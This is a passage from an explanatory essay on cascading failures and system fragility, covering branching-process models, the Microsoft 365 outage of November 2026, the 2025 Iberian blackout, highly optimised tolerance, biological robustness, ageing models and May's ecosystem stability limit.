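The single network shrinks gradually to nothing. The interdependent pair still has more than a third of its parts working after losing 38 per cent, but none after losing 39. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that networks with a few highly connected hubs, which withstand random damage well on their own, do worse when they depend on each other, because a hub may rely on a poorly connected partner that is easily cut off.

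The sudden collapse in the model depends on strong assumptions. A part always fails when its partner in the other network fails, because it has no battery or manual control to fall back on, and any piece that separates from the main body stops working. Real telephone exchanges have batteries, and engineers can sometimes run a separated piece of the grid on its own. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed in 2010 that the collapse becomes gradual if few enough parts depend on the other network. The model is therefore better evidence for the value of batteries and manual controls than for the claim that real infrastructure is close to sudden collapse.

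### Counting how many failures each failure causes

Dobson and colleagues showed that, in a large system, the load model behaves almost like a branching process, the kind of mathematics that people also use for epidemics. One failure causes a random number of further failures, on average λ (lambda). Each of those independently causes λ more on average, and so on. If λ is below 1, the expected total from one fault, counting the fault itself, is:

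1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

If a storm knocks out ten parts at once, the expected total is ten times as large. The table gives other figures, calculated from Dobson and colleagues' formula for the total number of failures.

| λ | Expected total from one fault | Median total | Chance that the fault causes no others | Chance of 100 failures or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 61% | less than 1 in 10 billion |
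| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 41% | about 1 in 57 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 37% | about 1 in 14 |

This is why a system can look healthy until λ is close to 1. Between 0.9 and 0.99 the expected total rises tenfold, but nearly all of the increase comes from rare, very long cascades. The typical fault still ends after one or two failures, so an engineer who saw only a few dozen faults would have trouble telling the two values apart. Even at λ = 1.1, when a single fault can take down the whole system, more than four in five faults still die out on their own.

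Higher load raises λ, but the effect is far from proportional, so an operator can't judge the effect of one increase from the last. In a very large system of the CASCADE type with loads spread evenly from zero to the limit, the average part runs at 50 per cent of its limit. If λ is 0.5 at that point, the expected total is 2. If demand then rises so that the least busy parts work harder while the busiest stay at the limit, λ reaches 0.9 and the expected total reaches 10 when the average load is 72 per cent. Raising the average load by another two and a half percentage points takes λ to 0.99 and the expected total to 100.

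Engineers usually try to prevent the first failure, or to list the most likely chains of events and block each one. Dobson and colleagues suggest also keeping λ under a ceiling below 1, which would limit the chains nobody has listed. They admit this means running the system with less load than it could carry, at a cost.

The branching model has matched real data at least once. *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation* (Ren and Dobson, 2008) analyzed nine years of outage records from a regional grid with about 200 lines. It grouped outages less than an hour apart into one cascade, then split each cascade into stages wherever outages were more than a minute apart. Of 396 outages, 296 came in the first stage and 100 in later stages, which puts λ at about 0.25. The model then predicted the distribution of cascade sizes well enough to pass a standard statistical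 test.

That figure is less reassuring than it sounds. Ren and Dobson had to leave out an episode with about 260 outages in two days because the records did not give their times. Their λ is also an average over nine years, so λ could be 0.2 most of the time and 0.95 on a few afternoons and still average about 0.25. An estimate from a single year of data falls within about 0.14 of the true λ only about two times in three, so an operator could not use this method to predict danger on a particular day. A branching process can predict how many parts will fail, but not which ones or why. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) notes that such a process does not represent the physics of how outages spread.

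### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026

The day before the FAA's ground stop, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of Microsoft's final report. Its severity varied by region and time.

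The trouble was in the gateway servers, which handle connections to Exchange Online and many other Microsoft services. In July, Microsoft had sent these servers a Windows update to fix an earlier problem. It introduced the update gradually and saw nothing wrong for more than three months. But the update contained a latent defect that caused "lock contention". A lock lets only one process at a time use a shared resource, and under heavy load so many processes queued for the same lock that the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem is worse on machines with more processor cores. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's load tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores.

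Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) names three conditions that exposed the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved onto the Exchange gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says this combination was within normal operating limits and would have been harmless without the defect. According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), Microsoft's preliminary report said that nearly 14 per cent of capacity was missing because of "an unrelated issue". The final report attributes the loss to maintenance, presumably based on better information.

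To illustrate such a combination with invented numbers, suppose everyone believes that 100 servers can handle 100 units of traffic each, but the defect makes them seize up at 80. Peak traffic is 6,000 units, or 60 per server. If 14 servers are out for maintenance, the rest carry about 70 each. If Teams adds 900 units while all 100 servers are running, they carry 69 each. Either change alone is safe, but with both, the 86 remaining servers carry just over 80 each and begin to fail.

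The failure then spread through load-shifting. When a server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic management moved its users to healthy servers, and the extra load made those servers more likely to hit the same defect. Within two hours, more than 80 per cent of the gateway servers were unresponsive. Barriers between regions should have stopped the spread, but they also failed, because of what the preliminary report called "a separate issue".

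After Teams traffic moved over, about 15 hours before the main outage, isolated servers began to fail in some regions. In the branching model, these were small cascades that died out while λ rose. This warning would have been hard to interpret at the time. According to Information Age, even after the collapse began, Microsoft's engineers took about three hours to establish that the high load came from missing servers and not from extra traffic.

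Overload also slowed recovery. In the invented example, once 80 servers are down, the remaining 20 face 345 units each, more than three times what even a perfect server could handle. Restarting servers one at a time doesn't help, because waiting traffic overwhelms each one as it comes back, as happened repeatedly at Microsoft. The company's usual tools for undoing a change didn't help either, because the faulty update was months old. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that engineers began installing a repair at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, fifteen hours after the outage began, and brought servers back in batches, starting with the Asia-Pacific region.

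Nearly all of this comes from Microsoft's own account. The company has an interest in presenting the conditions as normal and the defect as obscure, but parts of the account are unflattering, particularly those about the load tests and the regional barriers.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout that cut off Spain and Portugal spread mainly because the voltage was too high, rather than because load was rerouted onto overloaded lines. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that investigators found no earlier blackout had been caused this way.

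Grid operators have to keep voltage within a range. Power plants can help hold it down by absorbing reactive power, a part of the electrical flow that does no useful work but supports the voltage. If the voltage still rises too far, a plant disconnects to protect its equipment. It then stops absorbing reactive power and stops sending electricity down the lines, and lightly loaded high-voltage lines tend to raise the voltage. The next plant is therefore exposed to a higher voltage than the first one was.

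Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* draws on the final report of the expert panel that investigated the blackout. Calculations that morning had indicated that the grid could survive the loss of any single element. The first plants disconnected at 12:32. Soon afterwards the grid lost more than 700 megawatts of solar power around Badajoz, in western Spain, and nearly 1,000 megawatts more across five provinces in the next two seconds. Digital Substation describes the disconnections as self-reinforcing once the 400-kilovolt network passed 435 kilovolts. The links to Morocco and France disconnected, and the blackout was complete at 12:33:29.

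Small solar installations added to the problem. Data from manufacturers showed that many of the inverters connecting these installations to the grid had switched off because of high voltage. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* notes that small solar is sensitive to high-voltage episodes even when the voltage on the main transmission network is within limits. Grid operators were controlling the system without being able to see much of this small-scale generation.

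The blackout set off an argument about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants. The panel did not blame any one technology. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators that published the report, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, and differences in how plants regulated voltage. The panel had 49 members, and its chairs came from two grid operators that the blackout had not affected, so its report is a more independent source than Microsoft's report on itself.

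Of the models above, Watts's threshold model comes closest to this case, though it does not fit exactly. Each plant disconnected when conditions passed a set limit, but the effects reached beyond neighbouring plants. All the plants responded to voltage, which each disconnection made worse, and many had similar settings, so large amounts of generation could drop out within seconds. A fitted branching model might have described how many plants failed at each stage, but it would not have shown the role of voltage.

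### When a safeguard spreads the failure

In both cases automatic protection did roughly what its designers had intended. Whether a failure spreads depends mostly on what happens to the stress the failed part was under. A household circuit breaker that cuts off a faulty toaster also removes its demand for current. When Microsoft's traffic manager cut off a stalled server, the users' demand remained and moved elsewhere. When a Spanish solar plant disconnected, it protected its own equipment but left the rest of the grid with a higher voltage.

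Rerouting is still a good idea when the remaining machines have spare capacity and the fault is limited to one machine. It works every day for ordinary hardware failures. It becomes dangerous if the remaining machines share the defect, because the traffic manager then keeps exposing more machines to the conditions that trigger it. Teams could switch between two independent gateway systems of different design. Switching protected Teams users but added load to the gateway that Exchange Online could not leave. Office Watch quotes Microsoft's explanation that Exchange had no alternative "for scale reasons".

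When generation falls short of demand, the frequency on a grid drops, and automatic equipment disconnects some customers to restore the balance. This happened in Spain and Portugal, but too late to save the system. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage, so this standard defence against a power shortage was poorly suited to a collapse that began with overvoltage.

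Cutting a connection contains a cascade if it happens in time. When the lines to France disconnected, the Iberian Peninsula lost outside support, but the rest of Europe was protected. Only a small area of south-west France had brief disturbances, according to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*. Permanent separation would have been a poor solution, though, because Spain used power from France and Morocco to restart its grid. Power Peak Digest reports that Portugal's transmission network was fully restored by 00:22 the next morning and Spain's by 04:00.

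Microsoft had firebreaks too, but they failed when it needed them. Such barriers can have hidden defects that ordinary operation may never reveal, because small failures do not reach the barrier. The only way to find these defects is to test the barriers under something like the load of a real emergency. Restarting needs the same kind of test. Microsoft finally recovered by combining a repair with bringing servers back in batches, and a company can rehearse that before it has to do it with most of its servers down.

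How much traffic a system can reroute depends on how much spare capacity its servers have. To be able to lose a third of its servers and move their traffic to the rest, a company can normally run each server at no more than two-thirds of the load at which it fails. The company also has to know what that load is, and Microsoft did not know it between July and November.

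## Does optimising a system make it fragile?

Spare servers, second generators and wide firebreaks cost money every day but are rarely needed, so managers who want a more efficient system are tempted to cut them. Cutting them makes the system easier to overload. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle argue that a system can also become fragile even if its designers keep all the protection they have and put it where it does the most good on average.

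They call this highly optimised tolerance. They argue that engineering and natural selection make systems robust to the disturbances that shaped them, but very sensitive to design flaws and to disturbances that nobody allowed for. Doyle later put forward a less precise form of this view with Alderson, arguing that mechanisms for robustness create new fragility.

### A forest with firebreaks

Carlson and Doyle's main example is a forest on a square grid, 32 cells to a side. Each cell holds a tree or is empty. A single spark lands on one cell, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. Empty cells stop the fire. The yield is the share of cells that still hold a tree afterwards, averaged over all the places where the spark might land.

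Suppose the forester plants at random. More trees mean more timber, but they also join into larger patches. In a very large forest, once trees fill about 59 per cent of the cells, one patch stretches from side to side. Planting more than that lowers the yield, and a completely full forest burns down with the first spark.

A forester who knows where sparks tend to land can do much better. In one version of the model, sparks fell mostly near one corner. A computer started with an empty grid and added trees one at a time, always choosing the cell that gave the highest expected yield, and reached yields above 90 per cent. The cells left empty formed firebreaks around many small patches of trees where sparks were common and a few large patches where they were rare.

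Fire sizes in this forest had a heavy-tailed distribution, although the pattern of sparks did not. The forest is also fragile in two ways. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire spread to the next patch. And if sparks land evenly over a forest planned for clustered ones, large fires become more common than small ones, because large patches cover so much of the ground.

A randomly planted forest has neither weakness, because it has no planned layout to disrupt. But its yield is at best about 59 per cent, so being unaffected by the pattern of sparks is not a strong reason to prefer it.

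### Why the best design leaves rare sites exposed

Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, give a short derivation that needs no grid. Suppose an event strikes one of several sites. Site i has probability pᵢ of being the one, and the designer gives it an amount of protection rᵢ. More protection means a smaller loss:

lᵢ = rᵢ^(−β)

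β measures how quickly the loss falls as protection increases. In a strip of forest, doubling the number of firebreaks halves the length of each patch, so β is 1. In a square forest, doubling the number in each direction cuts each patch to a quarter of its area, so β is 2.

The designer has a fixed total of protection and wants the smallest expected loss, which is the sum of pᵢlᵢ over all the sites. At the best allocation, moving a little protection from one site to another can't help, so the last unit must save the same expected loss everywhere. That saving is βpᵢrᵢ^(−β−1). Setting it equal across sites gives:

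rᵢ is proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β))

lᵢ is proportional to pᵢ^(−β/(1+β))

The second line is a power law linking loss and probability. If β is 1, a site where events are a hundredth as likely suffers ten times the loss when one happens. The designer accepts this because protecting that site better would take protection away from places where events happen more often.

In an example with two sites, β is 1 and the total protection is 1. The first site receives 99 events in 100 and the second receives 1. An equal split gives each site 0.5, so the loss is 2 wherever an event strikes. The optimal split is proportional to the square roots of the probabilities, which gives the first site 0.909 and the second 0.091. The loss then falls to 1.1 at the first site and rises to about 11 at the second, and the expected loss falls from 2 to 1.2.

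If the two sites are actually equally likely to be hit, the optimal design loses about 6 on average, three times as much as the equal split. But the equal split does better only if the rare site receives more than about 9 per cent of events, which is nine times the designer's estimate. Fifty recorded events with none at the rare site would make a true share of 9 per cent very unlikely. If the designer's estimate were one in a million, however, the equal split would do better once the true share exceeded about 1 in 1,000, and ruling that out would take several thousand recorded events. Past data does not help if the pattern of events changes after the design is finished.

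Managers might take the benefit of a better design as savings. In the example, with the optimal split, they could remove 40 per cent of the protection and still have an expected loss of 2, the same as before optimisation. Their average results would look no worse, but the loss at the rare site would now be about 18.

### Large events that need no optimisation

Heavy tails can also arise without a designer. In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed the theory of self-organised criticality and illustrated it with a model sandpile. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (Marković and Gros, 2013) reviews this model and later models based on it.

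Grains of sand fall one at a time onto random cells of a grid. In the standard version, a cell that reaches four grains topples and passes one to each of its four neighbours, which may topple in turn. Grains leave only at the edge, and the next grain falls only after the avalanche has stopped. Avalanches are small while the pile is low, so sand builds up until the pile is high and large avalanches carry sand over the edge. The pile therefore settles near a critical point without anyone adjusting it.

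In the branching model of cascades, the critical point is where λ, the average number of further failures each failure causes, equals 1. Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, gives the probability of a cascade of size S at that point as falling as S^(−3/2). The chance of exceeding a given size therefore falls only tenfold when the size rises a hundredfold.

This theory also has a forest version, in which trees sprout at random, lightning is equally likely to strike anywhere, and each fire clears a patch that slowly grows back. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) compares this self-organised forest with the optimised one. The self-organised forest has fewer trees, a lower yield and a heavier tail of large fires. Its layout is much the same everywhere, and it is not especially sensitive to where lightning strikes.

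The two theories explain large fires differently. In the self-organised forest, a large fire starts like any other and happens to keep spreading. In the optimised forest, a fire is large because the forester left a large patch of trees where sparks seemed unlikely. A better map of the sparks would therefore help prevent large fires in the optimised forest, but not in the self-organised one.

A heavy tail isn't enough to tell which theory applies, and Carlson and Doyle consider it the least important feature of an optimised system. Optimising also doesn't always produce a heavy tail. Marković and Gros note that if sparks are equally likely everywhere, or confined to one small area, the best design has none.

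### What caution costs

Carlson and Doyle's forester cares only about the average, so one fire that burns a thousand trees is no worse than a thousand fires that burn one tree each. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) considered a forester for whom a loss twice as large is more than twice as bad. The best design for that forester has smaller patches of trees where fires rarely start, and the distribution of fire sizes no longer has a heavy tail.

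Risk aversion reduced the average yield only slightly. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the yield fell from 90.4 per cent to 90.0 per cent with one level of risk aversion and to 88.8 per cent with a stronger one. The effect looks larger when measured by the share of the forest given up to fires and firebreaks, which rose by about a sixth with the stronger level, from 9.6 to 11.2 per cent. That still seems worth accepting to avoid the worst fires.

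Newman and colleagues also conjectured that the cautious design would cope better with faulty firebreaks and with a changed pattern of sparks, but did not test this. The two-site example behaves as they expected. In the last row of the table, the designer minimises the average squared loss, which counts a loss of 10 as a hundred times as bad as a loss of 1.

| Design | Loss at common site | Loss at rare site | Average loss if the odds are 99 to 1 | Average loss if the odds are even |
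|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lowest average loss | 1.1 | 11 | 1.20 | 6.0 |
| Lowest average squared loss | 1.2 | 5.6 | 1.26 | 3.4 |

The cautious designer roughly halves the loss at the rare site but accepts a 5 per cent higher expected loss. This works because the designer who looks only at the average keeps adding protection at the common site until the last units reduce the loss there very little.

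Newman and colleagues say that caution could lead to larger losses in other models. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026), a tutorial based on humanitarian logistics, finds that spreading deliveries over several routes often costs less than planners expect, but that planners face a substantial trade-off when a network has few alternative routes.

Carlson and Doyle suggest stopping short of the peak yield and leaving more cells empty, a cruder remedy that engineers often use. Another remedy is to keep redesigning the system. Marković and Gros point out that a system can stay close to its optimum in a changing environment if it adapts constantly and its surroundings change slowly enough.

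Dividing ownership may also make an optimised system less fragile. Vorobeychik and colleagues object that complex systems rarely have a single designer, so they split a forest among as many as 16,384 owners, each looking after only their own trees. The owners surrounded their land with firebreaks even where lightning was rare. With between 16 and about 200 owners, the whole forest did nearly as well as under one planner in most settings, and it lost much less than the planner's forest when the lightning moved.

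Decentralising protected the forest against one kind of surprise, but the large fires grew larger as the number of owners rose, even with the lightning the owners had planned for. At the extreme, when each cell had its own owner and planting cost nothing, every owner planted a tree and any strike burned the whole forest.

### Responsiveness and stability

Systems that have to react quickly face a different trade-off, between responsiveness and robustness. In *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) studied networks in which each part changes at a rate given by a weighted sum of the states of the parts connected to it. Some parts also receive signals from outside. They define responsiveness as how strongly the network reacts to those signals, and measure robustness by the smallest change in the connections that would make the network unstable,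 meaning that a small disturbance would grow instead of dying away.

The simplest case has one part, which drifts back to its resting state at a rate a. Its responsiveness is 1/(2a), and its margin before instability is a. If a is 0.5, the responsiveness is 1. Reducing a to 0.1 raises the responsiveness to 5, but now a change of little more than 0.1 in the feedback is enough to destabilise it. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved a similar limit for larger networks. When the connections are symmetric, it is:

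responsiveness ≤ (share of parts that receive signals) × 1/(2 × margin)

A very responsive network of this kind must therefore have a small margin, but a network can also be both sluggish and fragile. Asymmetric connections loosen the limit, so the general result holds only while the asymmetry stays within bounds. Simplified models of ecosystems, networks of neurons and lines of cars showed the same pattern. In the traffic model, faster lines were both more responsive and more fragile.

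The proof applies to linear networks, and to other networks only while they stay close to equilibrium, so it is of little use for a grid that is already collapsing. It also depends on counting responsiveness as good performance. That makes sense for a brain that must react to faint signals, but a hospital's power supply should react as little as possible to a disturbance on the public grid. In that case a weak response is good performance, and it comes with a wide margin.

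Bouchaud describes a case in which the optimum lies at the edge of a collapse. Some people go to a restaurant partly because it is full, so the owner can keep raising the price up to a certain point without losing customers. Just beyond that point, attendance collapses, and a small price cut will not bring the customers back. The most profitable price is therefore right at the edge, and the owner sees no gradual decline in attendance before the collapse. In this example, too, caution costs little, because an owner who stays 2 per cent below the edge gives up only 2 per cent of revenue.

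### How far the models apply to real systems

Carlson and Doyle say that their forest model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". Taken literally, the model undermines their point. Manning and colleagues show that on a very large grid, the forester could prevent nearly all fire damage with firebreaks one cell wide, which take up almost no land. The later models avoid this by putting a price or a limit on protection. The fragility therefore depends on the assumption that protection is scarce, which is plausible for a power company.

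Data on event sizes do not settle whether optimising a system makes it fragile. Newman and colleagues' version of the theory predicts far fewer large forest fires than the records show, while another version, described by Manning and colleagues, fits them well. A theory passes only a weak test if it fits the data after someone has chosen which version to use. Bouchaud acknowledges that there is no "smoking gun" for self-organised criticality and related ideas in economics. The biological evidence also relies heavily on models. *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence*, for example, models an ageing immune system that becomes more vulnerable to rare infections as it adapts to past ones.

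A surprising failure in a highly engineered system does not show that optimising it made it fragile, because a poorly designed system can be fragile to expected and unexpected disturbances alike. In the Iberian blackout, a grid that could apparently survive the loss of any single element collapsed through overvoltage. But nobody has shown that the gaps in voltage control resulted from improving protection elsewhere, and they may simply have been mistakes. The same is true of Microsoft's load tests, which concentrated on the wrong machines.

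Showing that optimisation makes a system fragile would require comparing designs with the same budget. As a starting point, Carlson and Doyle suggest that a system is probably optimised if small rearrangements radically change its behaviour. Grid engineers could simulate an existing network, rearrange its spare capacity and protective equipment, and test both versions against familiar and unfamiliar disturbances. If the theory is right, the real layout should do clearly better against familiar disturbances, but lose most of that lead or fall behind against unfamiliar ones.

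## Are living systems less fragile than machines?

Carlson and Doyle meant their theory to cover organisms as well as machines. But unlike most machines, organisms repair themselves while still functioning and produce varied offspring. Natural selection has been removing the less viable offspring for more than three billion years.

Deutsch (2021), in *Does Collective Genetic Regulation exist?*, illustrates the difference with Linux, a widely used operating system. Its core program, the kernel, has over 27 million lines of code, and duplicating one line at random would probably cause a fatal error. But in many species of salamander, an egg with a second copy of its entire genome can grow into a fertile adult.

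The comparison makes the salamander seem more robust than it is. Doubling a genome keeps the genes in the same proportions, while adding a single chromosome changes them, and in humans most such additions kill the embryo. A fairer software equivalent of doubling the genome might be putting a second complete copy of Linux on the same disk, which would do no harm.

### Repair, sacrifice and overlapping parts

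Organisms can also stop damage from spreading. *Design for Robustness* (Kiakojouri, De Biagi and Abbracciavento, 2023) collects examples for structural engineers: a wounded tree grows new tissue that seals off the decay, some plants kill their own cells around an infection, and a spider can shed a leg that contains wasp venom. Buildings have a simpler version of this defence. When terrorists flew an airliner into the Pentagon in 2001, expansion joints confined the damage mainly to one segment. But builders have to choose where to put joints before any damage occurs, while a spider can shed whichever leg was stung.

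Another protection is degeneracy, in which different parts can do the same job in some conditions but do different jobs in others. *Degeneracy* (Whitacre, 2010) gives the example of two chemical pathways that cells can use to process glucose. Each can substitute for the other, even though their overall effects differ. Because such parts work differently, a single cause is less likely to disable all of them than to disable a set of identical spares.

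Degeneracy also lets spare capacity move to where it is needed. Suppose a hospital has three departments, each of which has three nurses and usually needs only two. If nurses can work only in their own department, the emergency department never has more than three, however many patients arrive. But if surgical nurses can also do emergency work, and children's nurses can also do surgical work, two surgical nurses can move to emergency while one children's nurse covers for them. Emergency then has five nurses and the other departments have two each, so the children's nurse has helped emergency even though children's nurses can't do emergency work.

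In simulations that Whitacre describes, systems with identical spare proteins tolerated mutations but could produce few new forms. Systems whose proteins partly overlapped in function tolerated mutations and could also produce many new forms, although the proteins' functions added up to the same total in both kinds of system. He acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the robustness of real organisms comes from this partial overlap, which is called degeneracy.

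Some planned systems have parts with multiple overlapping functions, so Whitacre goes too far when he repeats the claim by the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally that none do. For example, a phone can send a message over Wi-Fi or the mobile network, and Microsoft could move Teams between two gateways of different design. But engineers usually give each part one job, because unplanned overlaps make it hard to trace a fault. Perrow's interactive complexity consists largely of such overlaps, so the property he blamed for accidents may also keep cells alive.

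### Linux and a gut bacterium

*Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* (Yan et al., 2010) compares the control network of the bacterium *E. coli*, in which genes switch other genes on or off, with that of the Linux kernel, in which functions, or small pieces of program, call other functions.

*Linux Versus E. coli* (Zimmer, 2010) compares the network of genes in *E. coli* with the network of functions in Linux. Both are hierarchies, but fewer than 5 per cent of the bacterium's genes control other genes, while over 80 per cent of the Linux functions call other functions. Each top-level gene in *E. coli* switches on a fairly separate group of genes, and only 5 per cent of these groups overlap. In Linux, 80 per cent of the groups overlap, because programmers save work by reusing the same basic functions. Yan and colleagues conclude that the bacterium's network reflects robustness and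 the Linux network reflects cost-effectiveness.

Overlap helps when several parts can do the same job, but hurts when several jobs depend on the same part. Linux has a lot of the harmful kind, so its greater overlap does not necessarily contradict Whitacre. Programmers compensate by constantly revising the functions that everything else uses.

However, the two networks record different things. The gene network shows which genes switch on which others, but not which proteins a process needs to work. Nearly everything in the bacterium depends on its ribosomes, the structures that make proteins, so a map of those needs would also show heavy reuse. The result also depends on the level at which the software is studied. *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network* looked at whole software packages instead of single functions and found a modular structure much like that of gene networks.

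A more direct test would be to break the parts. Baba and colleagues (2006) tried to delete 4,288 of *E. coli*'s genes one at a time and failed with only 303, so the bacterium can do without almost any single gene when it grows in a rich nutrient broth. *Mechanisms of mutational robustness in transcriptional regulation* gives one likely reason. Most genes have few connections, so a random deletion is unlikely to remove a highly connected one. Many functions in the Linux kernel would also be easy to do without, because most of its code supports devices that any particular computer may not have. A fair comparison would have to count only the parts that each system uses in the conditions of the test.

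### When the body's defences cause the harm

A body can heal because its cells can divide, and cancer begins when mutations damage the controls on that division. Variation and selection then harm the body, because the cells that divide fastest leave the most descendants. Similarly, the immune system can recognise microbes it has never encountered because it generates receptors largely at random, but some of those receptors bind to the body's own tissues. In type 1 diabetes, immune cells destroy the cells that make insulin.

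In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms* (2008), Nayak, Salim and colleagues looked for weak points in the controls on cell division. They randomly changed the numbers in three published mathematical models by up to a hundredfold and measured how sensitive the result was to each step. In a model of the checkpoint that stops cells with damaged DNA from dividing, 13 of the 40 steps accounted for 95 per cent of the sensitivity. Many of the fragile steps matched the targets of cancer drugs in trials.

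The other two models give less support to the idea of a few fragile points. In one, the same 95 per cent was spread over 29 of 44 steps, and in the other over 57 of 74. The match with drug targets may also be partly because modellers and drug developers focus on the same well-studied proteins. Still, cancer is strong evidence that the machinery that normally maintains a body can also cause it to fail.

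### How people and machines wear out

Ageing allows a comparison in numbers. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given survival so far. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz showed that the human hazard rate rises exponentially with age *t*:

hazard rate = a × e^(bt)

In modern populations, adult death rates double about every eight years, so they rise roughly thirteenfold between ages 30 and 60 and again between 60 and 90. Many machines instead follow a Weibull law, in which the failure rate rises as a power of age. If it rises as the cube of age, it increases eightfold between a machine's third and sixth years but only 3.4-fold between its sixth and ninth.

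Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova explained both patterns with reliability theory. They assumed that the smallest parts do not age at all, so that each has a constant chance *k* of failing per year. If a system dies as soon as any part fails, its hazard rate is constant too, as Kirkwood (2015), in *Deciphering death*, explains. But suppose that an organ has *n* parts and works until all of them have failed. The chance that any one part has failed by age *t* is about *kt* while *t* is small, so the chance that all have failed is about (kt)ⁿ. The hazard rate is then:

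n × kⁿ × t^(n−1)

This is a power of age, as in the Weibull law. The system ages because it uses up its spares.

To get the exponential, Gavrilov and Gavrilova added that organisms start life with many defects. A factory can test each part before assembly, but a body assembles itself from untested parts, so the number that work at the start varies. If that number varies at random around an average *m* (following a Poisson distribution), averaging the formula over all the possible values of *n* gives:

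m × k × e^(−m) × e^(mkt)

Gompertz's law states that the risk of death rises exponentially with age through most of adulthood. One explanation is that the body, unlike a machine that relies on a few well-tested parts, relies on having many parts, some of them faulty from the start.

Vural, Morrison and Mahadevan (2013) object in *Increased Network Interdependency Leads to Aging* that this result depends heavily on how the number of working parts varies, for which they find no independent evidence. They also calculate that matching the death rates of very old roundworms would require about a tenth of a worm's cells to die every day, which is far too many.

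Their own model has no separate organs. Parts fail at random, and a part also stops if most of the parts it depends on have stopped, and can't be repaired until most of them work again. Damage builds up slowly at first, then the network collapses while half or more of its parts are still working. The model fitted death rates for six kinds of animal, from roundworms to Himalayan goats, and failure rates for 1980 Toyota and Chevrolet cars. Networks with few parts hardly aged. Faster repair made little difference to lifespan below a critical repair rate, but above that rate lifespan rose steeply.

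If Vural and colleagues are right, goats and cars age for the same reason, but their model's good fit is weak evidence for this. The model has four adjustable numbers, and a check found 214 combinations of them that gave curves similar to a single reference curve. *The Gompertz Law emerges naturally from the inter-dependencies between sub-components* lists several other models that also produce exponential mortality.

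Evolution helps explain why bodies don't repair themselves better. According to *On the heterogeneity of human populations as reflected by mortality dynamics*, selection is weak against defects that appear after reproduction, and energy spent on repair can't be used for offspring. So natural selection can produce a body that is robust in youth and increasingly fragile later.

The human body is still impressive by the standards of machines. In a rich country, a 30-year-old has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying within a year, after three decades of continuous operation with hardly any parts from outside. But a machine's owner can undo much of its ageing by replacing worn parts, including the most important ones, while doctors can replace only a few organs.

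### May's limit on random ecosystems

Ecologists once believed that complexity made ecosystems stable, since a predator with many kinds of prey can survive the loss of one. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes a 1972 paper by the physicist and ecologist Robert May as something of a polemic against this view.

May imagined *S* species, any two of which interact with probability *C*. The effect of one species on another is a random number that averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. Left alone, each species returns to its usual numbers at a rate of 1. A large ecosystem of this kind is almost certainly stable if

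σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if σ√(SC) is greater than 1. Stable here means that a small disturbance dies away. A species has about *SC* links, and because their effects are random and partly cancel out, their combined influence grows with the square root of that number. Once this influence outweighs the species' own tendency to return to normal, disturbances grow.

If an ecosystem has 100 species and any two have a 10 per cent chance of interacting, each species has about 10 links, and σ must stay below 1/√10, or about 0.32. With 1,000 species and the same chance of interaction, each has about 100 links, and σ must stay below 0.1. To keep the limit at 0.32, the chance of interaction in the larger ecosystem would have to fall to 1 per cent.

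Real food webs aren't random, though. A predator harms its prey and the prey benefits the predator, so the two effects have opposite signs. In 2012, Stefano Allesina and Si Tang corrected May's formula for this by multiplying the left side by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two effects (Thorne, 2026, *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*). The table shows the effect of a correlation of −0.5.

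| Type of ecosystem | Highest stable σ with 100 species | Highest stable σ with 1,000 species |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 10% chance of interaction | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Random, 1% chance of interaction | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| Predators and prey, 10% chance, ρ = −0.5 | 0.63 | 0.20 |

Ecosystems are also more likely to be stable when their species interact in separate groups. In an example that May took from earlier simulations, almost no random 12-species ecosystems were stable when 15 per cent of the possible links existed. When the same number of links joined species only within three separate groups of four, 35 per cent were stable.

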